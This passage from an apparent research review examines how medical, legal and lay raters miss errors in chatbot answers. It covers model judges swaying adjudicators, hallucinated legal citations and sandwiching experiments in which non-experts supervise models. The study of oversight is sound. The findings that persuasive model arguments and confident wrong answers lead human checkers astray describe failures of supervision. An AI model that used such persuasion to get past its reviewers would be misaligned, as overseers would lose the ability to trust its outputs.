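Another weakness of the comparison is that the groups didn't all mark the same sections. Of the 1,741 sections with several annotators, students covered 1,695, professionals 1,514 and AI researchers only 744. Students and professionals must have had at least 1,468 sections in common, so different material is unlikely to explain the gap between them, but it could explain some of the AI researchers' lead.

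The number of raters is a bigger problem. Cecil and Freedman calculated the confidence intervals by resampling answers, so the intervals show how much the results might change with different answers, but not with eight different professionals. One hurried doctor who reviewed many sections could have made the whole group appear to find fewer errors.

The disputed sections weren't a random sample either. If every annotator and GPT-5 missed an error that hadn't been planted, nobody ruled on it and the section counted as correct, so the true miss rates are probably higher for all three groups. Omissions may be especially likely to be missed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026) gave model judges pairs of clinical notes, one of which contained a known error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or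 alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. The gallstone advice is wrong because of what it leaves out, so a model judge could easily pass it.

### A negative gap with hundreds of errors

If a study compares quick experts with careful lay raters, the rating gap can be zero or negative even when there are many errors. The medical experts found errors in 692 of the 2,161 sections with factual claims, or 32%. (This is not an error rate for chatbots, because 140 of the 541 answers came from a model that had been told to insert a mistake.) Suppose all three groups read the same 1,000 sections, 320 of which contain an error, and perform as they did in the study:

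| Group | Errors found | Correct sections flagged | Sections accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical professionals | 38 | 10 | 952 |
| Students | 70 | 9 | 921 |
| AI researchers | 118 | 13 | 869 |

With the professionals as the experts and the AI researchers as the lay raters, the AI researchers missed 202 errors, so the missed-error share is 20%. The rating gap is −8 percentage points. Taken alone, this gap would suggest that lay people are harder to fool than doctors and that there is nothing to worry about.

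Comparing the two groups' verdicts section by section doesn't help here. The professionals reject only 48 sections, so this comparison can identify at most 48 errors that the students missed, or 4.8%. It also relies on the professionals' verdicts as the reference standard, and even a qualified doctor may miss errors when reading quickly.

### Separating training from checking

An experiment could separate the effects of training and checking by varying them independently. Researchers would recruit doctors and lay people, then randomly assign the members of each group to a short or long time limit, with or without access to sources. Everyone would mark the same sections using the same definition of an error, and the reference standard would come from a separate, slower review. The miss rates might look like this (the numbers are made up):

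| Conditions | Doctors | Lay raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 minutes, no sources | 70% | 90% |
| 2 minutes, with sources | 65% | 80% |
| 10 minutes, no sources | 50% | 85% |
| 10 minutes, with sources | 35% | 50% |

Doctors do better in every row, by 15 to 35 points. But a study comparing doctors in the first row with lay raters in the last would find that the lay raters' miss rate was 20 points lower. The table would also show what kind of help each group needs. Here, extra time without sources helps doctors a lot but does little for lay raters, who don't know enough to use it.

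Paying raters for accuracy may not substitute well for controlling their time and sources. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had online workers check sentences written by Google's Gemini, and offered some of them a bonus worth their full hourly rate for reaching 80% accuracy. On the sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, workers without AI help were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Practice seemed to matter more, as average accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds. Doctors and lay raters should therefore have had the same amount of practice before anyone compares them.

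### Corrected or persuaded

All of these miss rates depend on the rulings about disputed sections, and GPT-5's arguments may have influenced those rulings. This matters for anyone evaluating a model judge. On sections where the first-round annotators all agreed, only 2% of GPT-5's flags matched their verdict. After the medical experts ruled on the disputed sections, 90% of its flags counted as correct.

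In 12% of their judgments, the experts first said they would need to do more research, and in 22% they saw no error. They then read the objections to each section, whether from GPT-5 or an annotator, and made a final decision. They changed nearly all of the first group and over a third of the second to "error", which amounts to a fifth of all their judgments. But their instructions were to answer "assuming the comments are correct", so their answers don't establish that the objections were correct.

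Some of the changes look like real corrections. One expert initially passed a section that listed ulcerative colitis as a cause of greasy stools. GPT-5 objected that the disease is limited to the colon, and the expert agreed, writing "I was initially wrong" and explaining that the colon is well past where absorption happens. Experts also rejected some objections. An annotator denied that Rocky Mountain spotted fever causes long-term fatigue in teenagers. A fact-checker found no mention of this on hospital websites and agreed with the annotator, but the medical expert insisted it was a possible complication.

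Cecil and Freedman repeated the procedure on part of MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers with errors marked by specialists. Medical experts upheld 51 of the 65 objections that only GPT-5 had raised, and 32 of the 59 that only the original annotators had raised. GPT-5's objections may have been right more often, or they may have been better explained.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that adjudicators often favoured models' judgments over expert labels. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash rechecked news summaries that experts had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the original article. Each model gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported phrase it found. Two adjudicators then reviewed 141 summaries on which the models and the original label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the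 adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time in one dataset and 87% in the other.

Their decisions depended heavily on what the models had claimed. This table combines the two datasets and shows how often the adjudicators accepted a verdict that contradicted the original label:

| Verdict | Both models gave it | Only one model gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The summary contains an error | 43 of 44 | 29 of 34 |
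| The summary contains no error | 27 of 40 | 1 of 23 |

The models may have corrected the human labels. An annotator can easily overlook a small discrepancy in a long article, and once a model has quoted the phrase, anyone can compare it with the text. The adjudicators didn't accept every model verdict, since they rejected 22 of the 23 "no error" verdicts that came from one model alone.

A medical study also supports this reading. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had physicians recalculate 50 disputed medical scores, mostly without seeing the original answer or a newer one from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians' results matched the new answers 74% of the time and the originals 20%. The model's arguments could not have swayed the physicians who saw neither answer. However, the team chose cases where the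 two answers differed greatly, and GPT-4 had helped produce the originals, so this was largely a newer model correcting an older one.

The other reading is that the models persuaded the adjudicators, who saw reasons from the models but only labels from the original annotators. The adjudicators were two of the paper's own authors and had no special training in the task. They may have found it easier to agree with a specific claim of error than with a general statement that a summary was fine, which would produce the same pattern as in the table. If they couldn't settle a disagreement between themselves, a vote decided it. Both models' verdicts counted as votes, so when the models agreed with each other, their verdict won by three votes to two.

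People can be swayed this way. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a study in which crowd workers chose themes for quotations from community discussions. Their majority choices included 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions. GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1 when the researchers graded it against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, although its labels hadn't changed. Choosing themes is subjective, so doctors checking facts might be harder to influence.

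Wrong suggestions can still mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Both effects probably occur in the same study. When Jain and colleagues showed workers an AI's reasoning and verdict, the workers became more accurate on sentences the AI judged correctly and less accurate on those it misjudged. Showing only the search results and quotations the AI found raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and made no significant difference where it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adjudicators could likewise be shown the evidence for an objection without the model's argument or verdict.

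A study of missed errors could also measure persuasion directly by attaching deliberately false objections to some correct answers. If adjudicators uphold many of them, at least some of the errors that lay raters seemed to miss are probably the adjudicators' mistakes.

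## Legal advice judged by the public and by law professors

Comparing expert and lay ratings should work for legal questions with answers that anyone can look up, such as how long a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit, because a statute can serve as the reference standard. The comparison is much harder to interpret when the answer depends on whether a court would accept an argument, because good lawyers disagree about such questions.

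No published study seems to have had lawyers and lay people rate the same answers for correctness, for either type of question. Researchers have asked lay people whether they would act on a model's legal advice, asked law professors whether they prefer a model's answers to their colleagues', and checked models' statements of law against the sources.

### Lay people who preferred the model's advice

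*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 lay people in the UK. The researchers based 18 questions on posts in a British legal-advice forum, six each on traffic, planning and property law. GPT-4o answered all 18, and three UK lawyers each answered the six in their own field.

In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine of the model's answers and nine of the lawyers'. They rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half saw a label naming the source. The second experiment repeated the unlabeled version with 78 new people.

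| | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26 |

The preference for the model was statistically significant in both groups that saw no label, but not in the group that saw labels, so deference to a machine is unlikely to explain it. The labels mainly seem to have helped the lawyers. Ratings of the lawyers' advice were 0.56 points higher with a label, while ratings of the model's advice were 0.19 points higher. However, the evidence that labels changed the preference is weak (p = 0.04).

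In the third experiment, 110 other people tried to identify the source of the answers. Given one answer from a lawyer and one from a model, they would have picked out the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some people in the unlabelled groups may therefore have suspected which answers came from a model, but most could not have been sure.

The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words compared with 170, but harder to read. On the Lix scale, which combines sentence length with the share of long words, they averaged 72 ("very difficult") and the lawyers' averaged 57 ("difficult"). Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge while models sound confident. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers marked fewer errors in assertive text. The legal advice experiments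 can't separate these explanations, because the model's answers differed from the lawyers' in all of these ways at once.

The result may also depend on the particular lawyers. The significance tests suggest that other readers would prefer the same model answers, but three lawyers, one of them a co-author of the paper, can't represent the profession.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was right. They say that accuracy didn't matter for their purpose, and recommend that legal experts assess it in future. Without that assessment, the preference for the model's advice is not evidence that lay people missed any errors, because that advice could have been at least as accurate as the lawyers'.

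One of the published examples suggests a check would be worthwhile. Someone building a metal fence wrote that the council had refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. The model took the refusal as a sign that the fence broke local rules, and advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, a reader who followed the model's advice could give up a fence they were entitled to build.

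### Professors who preferred the model's answers

Experts can share lay people's preference. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 contract law professors from 14 American law schools. The professors supplied questions like those first-year students ask after class, and the team selected 40, ten each on cases and statutes, doctrine, hypothetical situations, and policy. Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM could consult the casebook that all the professors teach from.

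The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons of two answers, choosing the one they would rather give to a student. When one answer came from a model and the other from a colleague, they chose the model's 75.33% of the time on average. All 16 professors preferred the models overall, and the lowest rate for any professor was 56%.

The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to student learning. On average, 3.53% of the professors who saw a model's answer flagged it, compared with 12.06% for a colleague's answer. The rates for individual colleagues ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%, so at least one professor was flagged less often than either model.

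These flags don't give an error rate, because a correct answer can be flagged for confusing a student, and errors that no professor noticed weren't flagged.

### Better answers or persuaded experts

The professors may have preferred the models' answers because they were better, or because they were persuasive enough to sway even experts. The first explanation is plausible because Salinas and colleagues asked the professors who wrote the competing answers to spend no more than three minutes on each and to avoid research, as though a line of students were waiting. A model's answer could be better than one written under those conditions without being especially good.

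Models have also done well on tests that assess accuracy more directly. Vals AI (2025) compared AI tools with practising lawyers on 200 legal research questions, and the tools' average score was higher on 150 of them. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) lists the criteria as accuracy, authoritativeness and appropriateness. Better accuracy therefore probably contributed to the result, but the combined score doesn't show how much.

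But the professors also judged quickly, which makes persuasion more plausible. In trial runs, a comparison took 45 seconds on average, long enough to read two short answers but not to look up a case. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical professionals who could rely on memory found only 12% of the errors in chatbot answers. Contracts professors probably do better on doctrine they teach every year, but we can't tell from this study how much better.

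Salinas and colleagues tested whether writing style explains the preference. They scored each answer on seven automatically measured features, including length, readability, confident wording and references to legal authority. They then used a regression to predict each choice from the differences between the two answers' scores. An answer one standard deviation longer (on a logarithmic scale) had about 1.9 times the odds of being chosen. Answers that were harder to read were also chosen more often, which fits the lay preference for the model's denser prose. Confident wording made no clear difference.

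The models beat the professors more often than these features predicted, and the paper concludes that content explains at least part of their advantage. This is good evidence that the professors weren't just picking the longer answer, but it doesn't show that the content was correct. Some of the advantage could come from plausible misreadings of cases, which none of the seven features would detect.

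The test could also overstate the role of style, because the regression did not account for who wrote each answer. If the models' answers were both longer and more accurate, the estimated effect of length would include some of the effect of accuracy.

Experts may be harder to sway if they score style and substance separately. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), examiners marked several models' attempts at the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. They praised the style and language but gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions. The contracts professors gave only an overall preference, so one could have preferred an answer for its clarity despite noticing a mistake in it.

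### What agreement can show without an answer key

Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* quotes Sarath Sanga, a co-author of the paper, saying that there often isn't a right answer in law. The team therefore used agreement among the professors as evidence of quality. If two professors judging the same pair of answers usually make the same choice, they may be applying a shared professional standard, because private tastes would often lead them to choose differently.

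Salinas and colleagues compared the observed agreement between professors with a minimum, which is |1 − 2p| when a share p of the professors who judged a pair of answers preferred Gemini's. Two professors agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and on hypotheticals. The team reports that these rates are substantially above the minimum and concludes that the professors share a standard.

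However, by the paper's formulas, agreement cannot fall below the minimum, and it can exceed the minimum by chance. Suppose four professors compare two answers and split evenly. The minimum is then zero, but two of the six possible pairs of professors agree, so the observed agreement is 33%. Four professors who split evenly by tossing coins would get the same result.

A better benchmark is the agreement to expect if professors shared a general preference for Gemini but otherwise chose independently:

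expected agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Gemini won 75.92% of its comparisons with professors, which gives a benchmark of 0.58 + 0.06, or about 63%. On three of the four types of question, the professors agreed only about two to five points more often than that. On policy questions they agreed about 14 points more often, even though those questions are among the least likely to have a textbook answer. Gemini's win rate varied by type of question, but only enough to move the benchmark by a point or two. The paper mentions a second analysis that also supports a shared standard, but the main comparison is weaker evidence for one than it appears.

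Even perfect agreement would not show that the answers were right, because the professors could all have fallen for the same polished mistake.

Salinas and colleagues also checked whether the professors who wrote the best answers were less impressed by the models, which might happen if only the most skilled professors could see the models' flaws. They found no clear trend. But they measured a professor's skill by how often colleagues preferred that professor's answers, so the check can't reveal a mistake that the whole group shares.

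The models probably wrote better answers, on average, than professors in a hurry. But the team didn't grade any answers for correctness, so we don't know how many of the winning answers were wrong. Many could be graded, because the professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, including whether an offer expires once the other party makes a counteroffer. The models won about as often on these 24 questions as on the rest.

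### Checking statements of law against the sources

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) adapted 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit posts and gave them to three models from late 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered as if the problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, cited a specific provision, and summarised it. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, then looked up the provision and compared it with the summary.

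| City | Any error | Major error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The models did especially badly on local law. All 32 Sydney responses that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act contained an error, compared with 39% of those that cited Australia's federal Fair Work Act.

The lawyers graded the summary of the law, not the answer to the question, so these rates do not measure how often the advice was wrong. In one case, a model correctly said that a California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but cited the wrong subsection. The lawyers counted this as a minor error, though it would have done the tenant little harm. In another, a model said that a Sydney court could issue a warrant for a defendant who fled, but cited a provision about offenders challenging a parole decision. They counted this as a major error, though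 the advice about the warrant could still have been right.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish between whether a statement is correct and whether the cited source supports it. In spring 2024 they put 202 questions to commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and counted a response as a "hallucination" if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although their makers had advertised them as avoiding or nearly eliminating the problem.

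Refusals lower some of these hallucination rates. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI had one of the lowest rates, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, either declining to answer or citing nothing. Nearly half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination.

Many of the errors would be hard for a lay reader to spot. Westlaw's tool, for instance, cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Someone who clicked the link would have to read and understand the judgment to notice the problem.

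Answers that address the question more directly are not much more likely to be correct either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.08 between relevance and correctness.

More recent systems still make confident mistakes about the law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three systems on 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked each to rate its confidence. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 6.7% of cases, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. The researchers told the systems to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have inflated their confidence.

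The paper also includes a survey of 380 law students about their habits. Those who had come across several fabricated citations reported checking more often than those who had seen none (4.2 compared with 2.8 out of 5). The students did not judge the 60 verdicts, so the survey can't show how many of the mistakes they would have caught.

Without lay judgments of the same answers, error rates like these only put an upper limit on the missed-error share.

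### What a joint study would need

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) draws on earlier experiments that asked lay people and legal professionals the same questions about contracts. The participants judged contracts, not AI answers. When models answered the same questions as ordinary people would, most came closer to the lay responses than to the professionals'. If models also do this when giving advice, lay readers could find some of their errors especially hard to notice, because the answers would match what those readers already believed.

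A study of missed errors would need lawyers and lay people to judge the same statements, and it would have to keep points of law that someone can look up apart from matters of judgment. One of the questions in Schneiders and colleagues' experiments shows how the two mix. A landlord is threatening to evict a tenant for keeping a dog. The contract bans pets, but the landlord had said that a dog was fine. An answer might include these statements:

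| Statement | Type | Reference standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If a contract requires changes to be in writing, a spoken change may not count | Checkable | The relevant Supreme Court ruling |
| A court would probably accept that the landlord's promise changed this lease | Judgment | The range of opinion among several lawyers |
| The tenant should negotiate before going to court | Judgment | The range of opinion among several lawyers |

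For a checkable statement, a lawyer would look up the source, and lay raters would say whether they thought it was correct. This produces the four-cell table of right or wrong by accepted or rejected. The lawyer should also record whether any mistake would change what the client should do, so that citing the wrong subsection doesn't count the same as giving the wrong deadline.

On matters of judgment, several lawyers would answer independently, and the study would count a statement as wrong only if almost none of them would defend it. *LegalScope* (2026) gives some idea of how much lawyers' opinions vary, since two practising Chinese lawyers scored the same AI answers with a kappa of 0.68 for the relevance of the citations and 0.56 for the validity of the arguments. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) asked attorneys separately whether a chatbot had stated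 the law accurately and whether its service met professional standards. It would be sensible to separate those questions here too.

Counting checkable statements and judgments together could greatly inflate the estimate. In a made-up example, a study collects 100 of each. Twenty of the checkable statements are wrong, and lay raters accept 15 of them. A single lawyer rejects 30 of the judgments, and lay raters accept 24 of those. Treating every accepted item as a missed error gives 39 out of 200, or 19.5%. If other lawyers would defend 20 of the 24 judgments, the real figure is 19 out of 200, or 9.5%.

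Schneiders and colleagues have published all 36 answers and the individual ratings, so lawyers could start by grading those answers for correctness. That would show whether people were as willing to act on wrong advice as on right advice. Measuring the miss rate would also require new lay raters to judge whether each statement was correct.

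## Sandwiching experiments: non-experts working with a model

Lay readers who can't judge an answer on their own may do better if they can question the model that wrote it. The patient with the gallstone, for example, might learn about the 3 cm rule by asking whether the stone's size matters. Sandwiching experiments test whether this kind of help works.

Cotra (2021) proposed the design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, which also uses health advice as an example. GPT-3 was trained on far more text about illness than an average Reddit user has read, but it tended to write like a random internet user. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had.

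Cotra proposes choosing a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another, then finding a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of her examples, expert engineers train a model to write short programs, and people who can't code then try to match the result another way. In another, the task is translating between English and French, and the less capable group knows only one of the languages and perhaps has a dictionary. The less capable group might get help from other models that explain technical terms, or split the problem into small pieces and share it among many people.

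Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a set of rules:

| Party | What it brings | What it may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-experts | Good intentions and an understanding of the task, but not all the skills or knowledge it needs | Question, prompt or retrain the model, without any help from the experts |
| Model | Most or all of the knowledge needed, used unreliably | Answer and assist |
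| Experts | Enough knowledge to judge the result | Evaluate the result at the end |

The ban on expert help covers even existing written material. It is this strict because the experiment is practice for supervising models that know more than any expert, when no one will be able to provide such help. If a doctor corrected the non-experts along the way, their success wouldn't show that they could manage without one. Experts still have to check the result, because non-experts who have fallen for a wrong answer will think they succeeded. The non-experts therefore work until they are convinced that the model is doing the task well, and the experts check whether it is only after that. If it isn't, the researchers change the method and start again.

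A rating gap is the difference between expert and lay judgments made without help. In a sandwiching experiment, researchers try to bring the lay judgments up to the expert standard by having non-experts work with a model. The paired count can be used for both, but in a sandwiching experiment researchers also need to record how the non-experts do without the model, to tell how much it helped.

### Two tasks with a chatbot

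Bowman and colleagues tried a simple form of help, letting people chat with the model however they liked. The model was a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant trained with RLHF. One task used MMLU, which contains exam questions on many school, university and professional subjects. The other used QuALITY, which contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, so they lacked time more than expertise. All the questions had four answer options.

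| | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. The model's help closed 55% of the gap between individuals and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. These percentages are rough, because the MMLU expert score is the benchmark makers' guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the QuALITY expert score comes from readers with no time limit.

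The experiment was also easier than the full design. No experts took part, since the answer keys could replace them, and participants saw the correct answer after each question so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone supervising a model on questions nobody can answer would get no such feedback, though the feedback doesn't seem to have made much difference here, since accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. The model stayed fixed, so the results don't cover what happens when developers train it on people's judgments, which is the subject of the next section.

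Each task had five participants, and the team excluded the best one, who had scored 84% on MMLU or 89% on QuALITY working alone. Excluding them makes sense because someone that good isn't a non-expert, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help. The averages in the table are therefore based on four people per task.

Access to the model made people more confident, sometimes without good reason. On MMLU, the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions and was right on 81% of those. The remaining answers, about 16, made up nearly three-quarters of the vote's 22 errors.

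### Answering what they know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues' participants described fairly sophisticated ways of catching the model's errors. They asked for specific facts before asking for an answer, asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, and reset the conversation to see if the model would contradict itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for some of the improvement on MMLU, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others.

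On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and a replication found a larger difference (3.6 and 5.8). If cross-examining the model were what helped participants, longer conversations should have produced better answers. This is weak evidence by itself, because people probably talk longer about hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong.

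The MMLU scores fit the simple strategy remarkably well, though. Suppose participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they would have to know about 43% of the answers and guess a quarter of the rest correctly. If they instead copied the model on the 57% they didn't know, their accuracy would be:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

The observed figure was 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, because people often have partial knowledge and the model probably does worse on the questions people find hard. But participants could have reached about 75% without detecting any of the model's errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

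On QuALITY, the same calculation predicts 72%, and people scored 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues also found no relationship between the length of a conversation and its success on this task. A good way for participants to check the model was to ask for a quotation and look for it in the story. The chat may have let people verify answers on QuALITY, while on MMLU they may mostly have copied the model's answers.

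The know-or-defer strategy becomes less useful as models improve. Under the assumptions above, it adds 18 points to the accuracy of a model that is right 57% of the time, but only about 4 points to one that is right 90% of the time. In both cases people miss 57% of the model's errors, because they catch errors only on questions they could already answer themselves.

### When agreeing with the model would have been better

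Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions chosen so that people would know few of the answers. Each of 192 online participants answered four questions with two options each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They made a first guess alone, then questioned a model for as long as they wanted, using tips from Bowman and colleagues' participants. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its own answer, which the researchers had collected in advance, was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. (The paper names GPT-3.5 as the model people talked to, but in one place attributes the 75% accuracy to GPT-4.)

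Participants working alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time. This was a large improvement but significantly below the model's own accuracy of 75%, which they could have matched by copying its answers every time.

Copying it every time would still have been terrible supervision. A rater who always agrees with a model that is right 75% of the time scores 75% and accepts every wrong answer. Here are three made-up raters with the same overall score:

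| Rater | Accuracy when the model is right | Accuracy when the model is wrong | Overall accuracy | Missed-error share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always agrees | 100% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Catches some errors | 90% | 30% | 75% | 17.5% |
| Ignores the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 6.25% |

Researchers can't use overall accuracy to distinguish the first rater, who adds nothing to the model, from the third, who checks it independently. They therefore need to report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

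The figures in *Confirmation bias* are detailed enough to do this for the 192 participants. Each person faced one question on which the model's advance answer was wrong, and 72 of them got that question right. The rest of the table follows from the overall accuracy of 71%, so the numbers in its first row are approximate:

| | Participant ends up agreeing | Participant ends up disagreeing | Total |
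| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model is right | 473 | 103 | 576 |
| Model is wrong | 120 | 72 | 192 |
| Total | 593 | 175 | 768 |

The miss rate is 62.5% and the false-alarm rate is about 18%. Participants accepted 77% of the model's answers and 75% were right, so the rating gap is only 2 percentage points, even though missed errors made up 15.6% of all answers. The earlier invented example with a gap of zero is therefore plausible.

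The table also explains why people did worse than the model. They corrected 72 of its wrong answers but rejected about 103 of its right ones. In the notation used earlier, people improve on the model only if:

e(1 − m) > (1 − e)a

When the model is wrong 25% of the time, participants must catch wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject right ones to be more accurate than if they always agreed with it. These participants caught wrong answers at about twice that rate. If the model were right 95% of the time, they would need more than 19 times the rate, so someone who caught half the errors would have to reject less than about 2.6% of the right answers. The more accurate the model is, the harder it is for a rater to achieve higher overall accuracy than by always agreeing with it.

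The 72 corrections overstate how well people detected errors. When Recchia and colleagues read those conversations, they found that the model had argued for the correct answer in 20 of them, though it had given the wrong one in advance. In 12 others, the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, looked it up elsewhere, or seems to have chosen the right option by mistake. That leaves 40, about a fifth of the 192 wrong answers, in which the participant exposed a contradiction or worked out the answer by questioning the model. Errors would be harder to detect this way if the model defended its wrong answers more consistently.

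### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before chatting. This group scored 73% overall and the other group 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the questions the model got wrong, the group that read both arguments was clearly more accurate (p < 0.001). This may be the most useful result of the experiment, and reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden it. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison, so it needs repeating.

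The same group did worse on a score that rewards well-judged confidence. Recchia and colleagues point out that the others trusted the model more, and that it was usually right. Trusting such a model raises any score averaged over all the questions.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a larger recent experiment, reports the two cases separately. It tested more than 420 people on questions from nine sources, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the model. On the questions where the model was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the model.

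Xu, Dahmani and colleagues conclude that people gained mainly by adopting the model's correct suggestions. The help raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the second increase was not statistically significant. Those totals therefore don't show that people and the model combined their strengths. There were also few model errors that people could have corrected on their own, since only 8.9% of the full set of questions were ones that the model got wrong and people got right without help.

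### Checking the answer online

The participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment couldn't look anything up. In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on similar subjects, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first gave their own view, then read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then searched for evidence without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of questions worth researching, written by GPT-4.

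The non-experts' research didn't raise their scores above the model's. The group given a list of suggested research questions scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to be productive, so the list may have wasted people's time.

More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident still after researching it, even when it was wrong. A second wave of participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, showed the same pattern. Committing to a view before seeing the AI's answer didn't prevent the increase either, and the skin-diagnosis experiment had already given little support to that precaution.

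Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that participants trusted an answer's conclusion more whenever they confirmed any of its claims. One question asked which of two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral was better. The two differed by a single word. Confirming that GPT-4 had correctly translated "at the funeral" would not help participants choose between the translations, but it could easily make the whole answer seem more reliable.

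This explanation is plausible, but the web could also be responsible. GPT-4 was trained on much of the same material that people find in a search, so a question that misled the model might also mislead a careful researcher who had never seen its answer. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to track how confident people become in the same wrong options when they research the questions without the model.

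The experiment included a group of ten people who could have provided this comparison. They did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and scored 73%, about the same as everyone else. The paper gives only their overall accuracy, but if they were roughly as accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong as on the rest, they missed far fewer of its errors than a rater who deferred to it would have. The group was also small and not randomly assigned, and its scores varied widely. Two people scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%.

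### How much searching closes the gap

GPQA is a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that both experts and non-experts answered. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which summarises the original results, highly skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent over 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later recognised as flawed.

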